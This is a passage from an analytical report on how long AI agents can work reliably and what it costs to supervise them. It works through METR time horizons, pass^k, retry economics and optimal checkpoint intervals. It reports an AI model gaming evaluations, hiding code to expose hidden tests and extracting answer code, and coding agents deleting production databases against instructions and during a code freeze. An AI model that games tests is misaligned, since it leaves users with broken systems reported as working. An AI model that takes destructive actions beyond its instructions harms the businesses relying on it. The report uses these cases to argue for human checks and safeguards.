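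For the six models with corrected figures, the 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. A constant hazard rate would make it about a third.

METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview, reconstructed from the model's two horizons, implies that it would succeed at about 34% of 40-hour tasks and 65% of 8-hour tasks. If the billing job were like METR's tasks, an unsupervised agent would fail at it about two-thirds of the time, while a supervised agent would have about a 65% chance of getting through any one stretch between checkpoints.

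### How fast the horizons have grown

METR originally found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time is shorter without the early years, and even shorter on the larger suite.

| Models released | Original suite | Larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
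| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure in the last column uses old estimates for the models from before 2023, which METR did not retest. After the March correction, the doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, or a little over four months, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. The larger suite lowered the estimated horizon for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. As a result, GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old suite to 59 times as long on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The 89-day figure also covers barely two years of models, so it deserves less weight than the others.

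*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to an independent benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and finds a similar rate of growth, with a doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8) between June 2023 and February 2026. But its estimates of how long a task agents can do are much higher, at about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure, and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, four times METR's. That difference matters to the shop because it has to decide about one job now, which depends on what agents can currently do more than on how fast they are improving.

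### Why the scale runs out at 16 hours

To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and it has few left. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it puts at 8 hours or longer, and estimated the length of the rest. Since May 2026, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

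The interval around Claude Opus 4.6's estimate runs from less than a working day to a week and a half of full-time work. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR staff, including David Rein, warned people not to rely too heavily on such a noisy estimate. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, also declined to take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but she still thought the model's progress showed that her January forecasts were much too conservative.

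Cheating makes results on long tasks even harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

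The horizon then depends on what to do with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours |

The middle figure is the least informative of the three. Leaving out the runs removed the data for several long tasks, so its interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

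The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant to deciding whether to check an agent's work, because it is the closest to what a customer would experience. If a shop's agent fools the tests, the shop is left with a broken billing system and a report that it works. The figure may understate what the model could do, since an agent that takes a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without it. The problem isn't limited to one model. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs from early 2026 on tasks longer than 8 hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

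METR has since turned to other kinds of task. Its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 used just five tasks. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another was to judge a set of philosophical and conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and said that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

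The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff reportedly considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a test is very different from moving customer records, but no program can score either a test design or the harder parts of the billing job.

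### What a single success rate hides

METR's repeated runs, discussed earlier, show that agents tend to fail at the same tasks each time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, it would have succeeded on all six attempts for fewer than 2% of the tasks.

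Researchers measure this kind of consistency with a score called *pass^k*, the share of tasks at which an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. (The similar-looking pass@k is the share at which it succeeds at least once, which is a far easier standard.) If the agent's chance of success at task *i* is *pᵢ*, and its attempts are independent, then

pass^k = the average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks

Suppose the shop also has an agent that handles refund requests, and the agent gets 90% of them right. If it has a 90% chance with every kind of request, its pass^8, the chance that it gets eight requests of the same kind right in a row, is 43%. If it is always right about nine kinds of request and always wrong about the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. The second case is much easier for the shop to manage, since it can send the tenth kind to a person and let the agent handle the others unchecked.

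The measure became popular with tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark from the company Sierra in which agents deal with simulated customers under a company's rules. GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks on average. It succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. Those numbers are far out of date, but they show that an agent can complete a task once and fail it on another attempt, so a good demonstration proves little.

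Pass^8 is useful even to a shop that replaces its billing system only once, because the engineer could have the agent rehearse the move on a copy of the shop's data. The more consistent the agent is, the better a successful rehearsal predicts the real run. If the agent is inconsistent, the engineer will have to inspect the real run as well or switch over to the copy she has already inspected.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues, separates four qualities that an accuracy score mixes together or ignores. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with small changes, such as a reworded request or a tool that fails. Predictability is whether one can tell in advance when it is likely to be wrong, and safety is how bad its failures are. The paper defines 12 measures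 of these qualities and applies them to 14 models on two benchmarks. Its main finding is that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy rose considerably.

This supports the reply from compounding errors, but the paper dates from February 2026, so it cannot cover the strongest current models. The four qualities also affect checkpoints differently. An agent that fails often but can detect its own uncertainty could ask for the engineer at the right moments and need few scheduled reviews. If an agent fails rarely but with full confidence, someone needs to review all its work, or at least any work where a mistake would be expensive.

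### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmarks use tasks designed as tests. There was little systematic evidence about tasks that people gave to agents because they wanted the work done until September 2026, when OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a report on how its own researchers use coding agents.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 human-hours involved at least one human intervention, which OpenAI describes as "significant human steering".

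These successes came from supervised agents, so they aren't evidence of what unsupervised agents would achieve. Some of the agents might have succeeded without the intervention, since a researcher may have stepped in because she changed her mind about what she wanted, or to save ten minutes. OpenAI also left out every task whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Those tasks may include silent errors, which are hard to classify for the same reason they are hard to notice, so the published success rates may well be too high.

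In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeed on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents are improving fast. In October, they did better on tasks of 4 to 8 hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could do at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. But that success rate is still low. METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring, gives about 80% for the shorter tasks and 70% for the longer ones.

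Task length reduces success less than simple compounding predicts. If agents succeed at 46% of the shorter tasks, a constant hazard implies 21% on tasks twice as long, but the actual figure is 35%. As with METR's data, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this pattern. If each further doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor as the step from the first row to the second did in October, agents would succeed at about 12% of 40-hour tasks. That is a guess from two data points, but it is far below the 34% on METR's curve.

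The kind of work seems to matter as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from the same report, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also cites OpenAI's warning that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The billing job is more like the infrastructure and serving work than like monitoring a training run.

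In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks these figures discredit the better-known charts. He estimates from company data that the 80% horizon is about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He calculates that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, is more than 100 times too high. In September he read OpenAI's first set of data as showing almost no growth in the 80% horizon between January and July. He also finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

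His multiples compare the company data with *extrapolations* from METR's results. The longest 80% horizon in METR's data file is 3.1 hours, about 12 times his figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. The gaps are still very large, even though METR's model was older than the ones in the company data.

Some of the slow growth at 80% may reflect impossible requests rather than the limits of agents. Suppose one request in ten is impossible as written, because a file is missing or the researcher has asked for the wrong thing. An agent then has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If two in ten are impossible, it has to succeed at all the others, and no improvement in the model could take it past 80%. Success on longer tasks, where the rate starts much lower, would keep rising. OpenAI's data could therefore show agents getting much better at four-hour tasks while the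 80% horizon hardly moves. Naam tries to adjust for this, and he says the uncertainty in his adjustment does not change his conclusions much. But a horizon measured in minutes is very sensitive to such corrections.

Whatever the right correction is, the shop's engineer will also give the agent some instructions that are wrong or incomplete, and someone will have to notice them.

### Why tests and real work disagree

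Part of the gap comes from whose hours are counted. METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knows the code would be faster, and METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs. Naam mentions estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold. If OpenAI's classifier estimates hours for a researcher who knows the project, one of its hours could equal several of METR's, which would account for a good part of the twelvefold gap. The same ambiguity affects the billing job. Work that takes 40 hours for an engineer who has run the old system for years might take a contractor 150, and METR's horizons apply to the contractor's hours.

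That does not make the agent more useful to the shop, because the agent, like the contractor, doesn't know that the wholesale customers pay in arrears or that someone changed the meaning of the price column in 2019. METR writes its tasks so that neither people nor agents need such knowledge. In real work, much of this knowledge is in old conversations or people's heads.

Real work also has vaguer goals than METR's tasks. Much of Witkin's criticism in *Against the METR graph* is based on limitations that METR itself lists. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgment about what counts as a good result. None of the tasks involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of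 workers. That seems too strong, since agents at OpenAI also improved quickly during 2026, but he is right that METR's chart doesn't show how often agents would succeed at real work.

People also set a higher standard than automatic tests do. METR found that agents score substantially lower when it judges the whole result instead of scoring it automatically. In the SWE-bench benchmark, agents fix reported problems in public software projects and pass if the project's tests pass. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, rejected half of the passing fixes. Their reasons included poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

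A rejection of this kind is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because clumsy code can still charge customers the right amount, and a human programmer would normally get comments and a second try. For the shop, some of the rejected work would be good enough and some would need extra maintenance for years. But the finding shows that code can pass its tests and still be rejected by the people responsible for it.

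Studies of paid work apply the stricter standard directly. The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tested agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, and measured how often a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. Several generations of models have appeared since, so that figure is only a starting point. More recently, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

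One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and an agent can fall short of an employee and still be worth using at a fraction of the price. The same applies to most of the figures here. An unsupervised agent that succeeds at 35% of half-day tasks would be a bargain if failures were obvious and cost nothing, because the shop could discard them. METR's tasks come close to those conditions. As METR acknowledges in the list that Witkin quotes, very few of them carry a penalty for mistakes, so an agent can usually see that one approach has failed and try another. The billing agent can do that too while it works on a copy of the records, but not after it has charged 10,000 customers the wrong amount.

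## What it costs to let an agent work unchecked

Suppose failures really were obvious and harmless. The billing agent works on a copy of the shop's records, the engineer looks at the result only when the agent has finished, and if the result is wrong the agent starts again from nothing. If each attempt has the same chance of success *p*, the shop needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so

cost of one finished job = cost of one attempt / *p*

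An agent that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average, and the shop pays for all of them.

Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put prices into this formula. The agent takes 80 steps, at $0.22 each, to do what a person does in an hour, so that work costs $17.60 in computing. A person costs $150 an hour, including benefits and overheads. The agent's half-life is 5 hours, the top of Stakenborg's range for the best models of the time. The first version assumed a constant hazard, but after a comment from Ord, Stakenborg added a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.7. Readers can compare the two curves in an online calculator, *The Half-Life Tax*.

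| Task length | Person | Agent, constant hazard | Agent, Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $150 | $20 | $22 |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $427 | $369 |
| 16 hours | $2,400 | $2,588 | $1,346 |
| 24 hours | $3,600 | $11,767 | $3,375 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $180,224 | $13,744 |

These figures leave out the cost of reviewing the attempts. For anything up to a day's work, the agent is far cheaper than the person on either curve. It stays cheaper while its success rate is above $17.60 divided by $150, or 11.7%. The success rate falls to that level at 15.5 hours with a constant hazard, which Stakenborg rounds to 16, and at about 25 hours on the Weibull curve (Stakenborg puts it at roughly 24). The 40-hour billing job is longer than both, so the agent costs more than the person on either curve.

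A shop would give up after a few failures and pay the engineer rather than spend $180,000 on a $6,000 job. It can also use the 11.7% threshold to decide whether to try the agent at all. One attempt at the billing job costs $704 and saves $6,000 if it works, so it is worth making only if the chance of success is above 11.7%.

The model is rough, and some of its numbers conflict. In one table in the original post, an 8-hour task costs half as much with an agent as with a person, but in another, at nearly the same price per step, it costs one and a half times as much. The figures above follow directly from the formula.

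### Why a longer horizon helps more than cheaper computing

Under a constant hazard, the crossover has a simple formula:

crossover = half-life × log₂(person's hourly cost / agent's hourly cost)

Halving the price of computing adds one half-life, or 5 hours, to the length of the longest job the agent can do more cheaply than a person, because it adds one to the logarithm. Doubling the half-life doubles that length. The next table, calculated from the same inputs, shows the new crossover on each curve.

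| Change | Crossover, constant hazard | Crossover, Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 h | 25 h |
| Computing at half the price | 20.5 h | 37 h |
| Computing at a tenth of the price | 32 h | 71 h |
| Half-life doubled to 10 hours | 31 h | 50 h |

With a constant hazard, cutting prices tenfold achieves about as much as doubling the half-life. With the Weibull curve, cutting prices tenfold does more than doubling the half-life, because success falls off more slowly on long tasks and lower prices make many more attempts affordable. Halving prices still does less. Stakenborg's conclusion that the half-life is "the whole game" is therefore too strong for the Weibull curve.

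The crossover also depends heavily on the starting prices. Stakenborg allows $0.02 to $0.55 a step, 50 to 120 steps an hour, and $100 to $200 an hour for the person. At those rates, the agent costs between $1 and $66 an hour. With a constant hazard and the half-life fixed at 5 hours, the crossover could be anywhere from 3 to 38 hours.

### The same calculation with newer agents

A 5-hour half-life was out of date by spring 2026, and the figures for the billing job change a lot with more recent success rates. The table keeps Stakenborg's price of $704 an attempt, although newer models may well cost more or less per step. The last column adds 8 hours of the engineer's time, a fifth of the job's length, to review each attempt.

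| Assumed success rate on 40-hour jobs | Average attempts | Computing only | With 8 hours of review per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Stakenborg's Weibull curve) | 19.5 | $13,744 | $37,172 |
| 12% (extrapolated from OpenAI's own work) | 8.3 | $5,867 | $15,867 |
| 34% (METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview) | 2.9 | $2,071 | $5,600 |

An engineer would cost $6,000. The unchecked agent costs about a third as much on METR's curve and about the same on the extrapolation from OpenAI's data. If someone has to review every attempt, the saving on METR's curve nearly disappears, and the OpenAI extrapolation shows a heavy loss. Review at this rate raises the break-even success rate from 11.7% to 31.7%, and even free computing would lower it only to 20%.

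The result depends even more on whose hours are used to measure the job. If the engineer's 40-hour job would take a contractor 150 hours, METR's curve gives the agent about a 15% chance of success, and at 80 steps per contractor-hour each attempt costs $2,640. The expected cost is then about $17,500, compared with $6,000 for the engineer. A company whose own staff know the system well therefore has less reason to give the job to an agent than one that would have to hire a contractor.

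### When another attempt doesn't help

Dividing by *p* assumes that every attempt at a job has the same chance of success. METR's repeated runs showed that agents tend to fail at the same tasks each time, which makes retries more expensive than the average success rate suggests. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance at half of the shop's jobs and an 8% chance at the other half. Its average success rate of 34% implies 2.9 attempts per job, but the true average is 7.1 because the hard jobs need an average of 12.5 attempts each. If the agent can never do some of the jobs, the average is infinite.

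Newer agents may fail more randomly. On SRE-Bench, one of the benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model solved 88.0% of the problems in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so three more attempts solved most of the problems it had first failed. A comparison model rose only from 55.9% to 68.7%, but would have reached about 96% if its attempts had been independent. One benchmark can't establish a trend, but a team could learn whether its own agent fails randomly by checking whether second attempts ever work.

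In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) of METR objects more broadly to the retry model, arguing that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. Few tasks fall in between, where an agent would eventually succeed but at more than the human price. In Stakenborg's model many tasks fall in this range, because every job past the crossover is possible at some price. If Cunningham is right, jobs like the $13,744 billing job are rare. The agent would usually either finish in a few attempts or fail however many the shop paid for.

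METR (2026) has since tried to measure the point at which spending more on agents stops being worthwhile. It calls this the "expenditure horizon", the sum at which human and AI effort achieve the same progress on a problem. Its test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that human contributors needed roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, started from an already highly optimised record and made only small contributions. That fits Cunningham's view, but a record that many people have already improved leaves little easy work. METR also considers the estimate of human cost very uncertain.

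In practice, the shop should stop retrying early. In the worst case, the agent always succeeds at 34% of such jobs and always fails at the rest, so a second attempt would not complete any more of them. One attempt, followed by the engineer where necessary, costs an average of $704 plus 66% of $6,000, or $4,664, which is still less than $6,000 for the engineer alone.

The model also assigns no value to a failed attempt, though Stakenborg acknowledges that finishing a 70%-complete job can be faster than starting from scratch. A $704 attempt costs as much as 4.7 hours of the engineer's time, so it saves money if it spares her five hours of work, even if the code never works as delivered. But she did not write the code, so she has to check which parts are sound. If she spends five hours checking and then discards all of it, the failure costs the shop about twice the amount in the model. Partial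 work is probably worth most when the fault is easy to locate, such as a missing report, and least when a wrong assumption affects the whole job.

### Whether agents cost more per hour as they take on longer jobs

In Stakenborg's table, an hour's worth of work costs $17.60 whether the job takes one hour or forty. In the original post, the hourly cost rose somewhat with the length of the job, because an agent has to reread an ever longer record of its work. This raised the cost of a 40-hour attempt from $704 to $950 and the constant-hazard total to $243,000. The evidence suggests that the hourly cost can rise much faster near the limit of what a model can do.

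Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the hours that task takes a person. Ord read the figures off a METR chart of time horizon against spending. The line for people is roughly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task, but every agent's line eventually flattens as further spending adds less and less task length.

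Each agent therefore has a "sweet spot", the task length at which an hour of its work is cheapest. Ord found that the hourly cost at this length ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with at least $120 for a human engineer. Costs rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on 2-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. An agent that costs $120 an hour would have to succeed in 80% of its attempts to compete with Stakenborg's $150-an-hour engineer, but at its 50% horizon it succeeds in half.

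Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, though it is based on a small number of models. He was puzzled by how expensive OpenAI's models looked. METR suggested on its page that the prices for those models were only estimates, so the true costs could be several times lower.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord's chart covers only models that were the best available when they came out. Companies can later get the same ability from smaller models, shorter reasoning and better chips. On a set of difficult maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of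 ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold per year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate small models' ability and that the fall may slow.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models. A job that last year's agents could do therefore gets cheaper every year, while one at the limit of what agents can do, as a 40-hour billing system still is, requires paying for the newest agent.

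Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that longer tasks need more computing just as they need more human work, so agents become less competitive only if their costs rise as a *fraction* of human cost. Ord's hourly measure already accounts for this by dividing by human time, so the disagreement is about whether the fraction has been rising. According to the Redwood post, most progress in 2025 probably came at a roughly constant fraction, but the post illustrates its argument with made-up data, so Ord's few real curves are stronger evidence.

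Prices could also rise for a while. In a later analysis, Epoch AI considered a shortage of computing power likely if current trends continue, and expected it to affect long agent runs most. Either way, price matters less than growth in agents' time horizons. Under the constant-hazard formula, a tenfold fall in price would move Stakenborg's crossover from 15.5 hours to 32, while horizons that doubled every four months for a year would move it to 124.

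### Errors that other work builds on

Discovering an early error, such as confusing cents with dollars, only at the end of the job adds little to computing costs. Redoing the whole job costs $704, compared with $141 for redoing the first 8 hours. The $563 difference would pay for less than four hours of the engineer's time. Late discovery gets expensive when people outside the job have started to rely on the result.

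Suppose the shop switches to the new system and charges 10,000 customers the wrong amount. If one in ten writes to complain, and each complaint takes 15 minutes of a $30-an-hour employee's time, answering them costs $7,500. This is more than the engineer would have charged for the whole job, and it doesn't include refunds, lost customers or the time needed to find the error. The formula includes none of these costs, and it counts a wrong result as a success if someone accepts it.

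An agent can also do more damage repairing its own mistake than the mistake did. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, created duplicates by mistake while working for Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club. When it tried to delete them, it deleted the community's whole live database. Amazon, which hosted the data, restored it within 24 hours, after Grigorev upgraded to a more expensive support plan.

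### Actions that a retry cannot undo

The best-documented case of this kind is PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task on 24 April 2026 when it deleted the company's live database and backups. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

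The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that some of PocketOS's clients effectively had to stop doing business. Early reports described months of lost customer data, but the company eventually recovered it. Most of the details come from the founder, Jer Crane, who had reason to be angry with his suppliers. Under Stakenborg's model, the estimated cost of this failure would be $17.60 if the routine task was an hour's work.

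TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway let one request wipe the data without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. The agent's access token also worked well beyond the test system where the trouble began. A review after every 8 hours of work would not have stopped a nine-second deletion. Requiring human approval before any deletion could have stopped it, and so could a narrower token. Backups stored elsewhere would have made the mistake far less serious. Grigorev chose similar measures after his own accident. He did not change the agent, but added more backups, daily tests that they worked, and protection against deletion.

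Telling an agent to leave live systems alone is not enough if it can still access them. Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent such changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

A shop can't use accidents like these to estimate how often to expect one, because they make the news for being dramatic and human engineers delete databases too. But it can work out how much damage would cancel the agent's saving. For each success, an agent with a 34% success rate fails about twice and saves about $3,900 compared with the engineer. That saving disappears if the average failure does about $2,000 of damage, for example if one failure in fifty does $100,000 and the rest do none. If the engineer also spends 8 hours reviewing each attempt, the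 saving falls to $400, and average damage of about $200 per failure would erase it.

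## How often a human check pays for itself

If a shop checks the billing agent's work only at the end, a failed check means redoing the whole job. If the engineer checks every few hours, a failure means redoing only the work since the last good check. But each check takes some of her time, so checking too often is expensive too.

Let *h* be the hazard rate per human-hour of work, *a* the cost of running the agent for an hour's worth of work, *c* the cost of one check, and *s* the checkpoint interval. Assume that the hazard is constant, that a check finds any error made since the last one (real reviewers miss some), and that the agent then redoes that stretch from the last good state. The agent completes a stretch without a fatal error with probability e^(−h·s), so it needs e^(h·s) attempts on average. Each attempt costs a·s for the agent and *c* for the check. Therefore

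cost per finished hour = (a·s + c) · e^(h·s) / s

With a short interval, each check covers very little work. With a long one, the exponential term takes over. Setting the derivative to zero gives

a·h·s² + c·h·s = c

which is a quadratic equation with the solution

s = ½ · [√((c/a)² + 4c/(a·h)) − c/a]

When checks are cheap, the best interval is short compared with the time between errors, and the middle term of the quadratic hardly matters. Dropping it leaves a square-root rule:

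s ≈ √(c / (a·h))

The billing example uses the computing cost of $17.60 an hour from the previous section and assumes that a check takes 15 minutes of the engineer's time, which costs $37.50. The figures in the table are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Half-life | Best interval | Cost per hour of work | Whole 40-hour job | Same job, one check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 3.0 h | $46 | $1,825 | $189,824 |
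| 20 hours | 6.8 h | $29 | $1,170 | $2,966 |
| 80 hours | 14.7 h | $23 | $916 | $1,049 |

The engineer would charge $6,000 to do the job herself. An agent with a 5-hour half-life has almost no chance of completing it alone, but if she checks the agent's work every three hours, the job costs less than a third as much. The agent has to redo about a third of its attempts, so she makes roughly 20 checks, which take her about five hours in total.

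Checkpoints also lower the reliability that an agent needs. To beat the engineer's price on a 40-hour job, an agent needs a half-life of about 13 hours if the engineer checks only at the end, but only about 40 minutes if the engineer checks at the best interval. The success rates that OpenAI reported for its own researchers' tasks in October imply half-lives of roughly 3 to 4 hours, if we use the midpoint of each range of task lengths. If the half-life is 3 hours, the engineer should check every 2.2 hours, and the job would cost about $2,300.

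The shop doesn't need to find the exact interval. With a 5-hour half-life, the total cost is $1,919 if the engineer checks every two hours and $1,879 if she checks every four. The square-root rule gives 3.9 hours instead of 3.0, which adds only 2.5% to the cost. Even the 8-hour interval from the start of this report would bring the total to only $2,703, but checking every 15 minutes would bring it to $6,940, because the engineer would spend as long checking the work as she would have spent doing it. The earlier objection to having a person approve every edit rests on the same arithmetic.

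Overestimating the half-life costs more than underestimating it. If the engineer thinks it is 20 hours when it is really 5, she checks too rarely and pays 31% more than she needs to. If she makes the opposite mistake, she pays 14% more. A shop that is unsure about a new agent should therefore start with frequent checks.

### The same problem on computers that crash

Computer operators worked out a version of this rule half a century ago. Long programs on unreliable machines periodically save their state, so that a crash doesn't send them back to the beginning. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, found that the least time is lost when

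interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

Young's example was an IBM 360/50 that had 19.5 errors a week, or about one every 14.7 hours of running time. Saving the machine's state took 15 seconds, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used Young's interval for fifty years.

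The rule for agents has the same form. A $37.50 check costs as much as 2.1 hours of the agent's work. With a 5-hour half-life, fatal errors are 7.2 hours apart on average. The square root of the product of these two times is 3.9 hours.

Young's formula has an extra factor of 2 because he assumed that operators notice a failure about when it happens. On average, a crash comes halfway through an interval and destroys half an interval's work. A silent error goes unnoticed until the next check, so all the work in the interval has to be redone, even if the error came in the last few minutes. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) includes this larger loss in its model of silent errors on supercomputers. Because silent errors waste about twice as much work as crashes, the best interval is shorter by a factor of about √2.

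Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, found that a rule equivalent to Young's, with an adjustment for very slow saves, never lengthened a run by more than about 4.4%. He also showed that the time needed to restart after a crash has no effect on the best interval. For agents, recovery time has only a small effect. If the engineer spends another 15 minutes after each failed check explaining the mistake so that the agent doesn't repeat it, the bill rises from $1,825 to about $2,080, but the best interval only falls from 3.0 hours to 2.9. The interval barely changes because she can't avoid much of the extra cost by checking more or less often.

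That explanation is often necessary. Young said that failures cluster in practice "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't". Neither his formula nor the one for agents accounts for this clustering.

### Saving work is different from checking it

An agent can easily save a copy of its files every few minutes, but a copy is only useful if it predates the error. Aupy and colleagues describe a machine that keeps only its last three saved states and whose errors take a while to show up. When a save takes ten minutes, the machine should save about every 100 minutes, and the risk that an error spoils all three copies during a ten-day job is about 1 in 2,600. When a save takes one minute, the interval that seems best falls to less than 35 minutes. All three copies are then so recent that the risk rises to about one in two. The shop should therefore always keep the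 last copy the engineer has checked, even after the agent makes newer ones.

In *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014) recommend verifying the data just before each save. The save time in the interval formula then has to include the time for the check. For an agent, the check takes up almost all of that combined time.

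Unchecked copies can still help the engineer find an error. After a failed check, she could look at a copy from the middle of the stretch and restart from there if it is sound. At a 3-hour interval this isn't worth her time, because another look costs $37.50 and has only about an even chance of saving half of the $53 worth of computing. At a 14.7-hour interval, half a stretch costs $129 to redo, so the extra look pays for itself.

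Real jobs also have natural stopping points. A half-written program is hard to review, so the engineer may prefer to check at the end of a stage. Benoit and colleagues work out where to put the checks in a chain of tasks by dynamic programming, which goes through the stages in order and records the cheapest way to reach the end of each one with verified work. Suppose the billing job consists of 6 hours reading the old code, 10 moving the records, 16 rewriting programs, 6 testing and 2 switching over. With a 20-hour half-life, the cheapest plan has a check after every stage except testing and costs $1,269, only about $100 more than with evenly spaced checks. A check after testing would add $19, so it isn't worthwhile on these costs alone.

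### When more work takes longer to review

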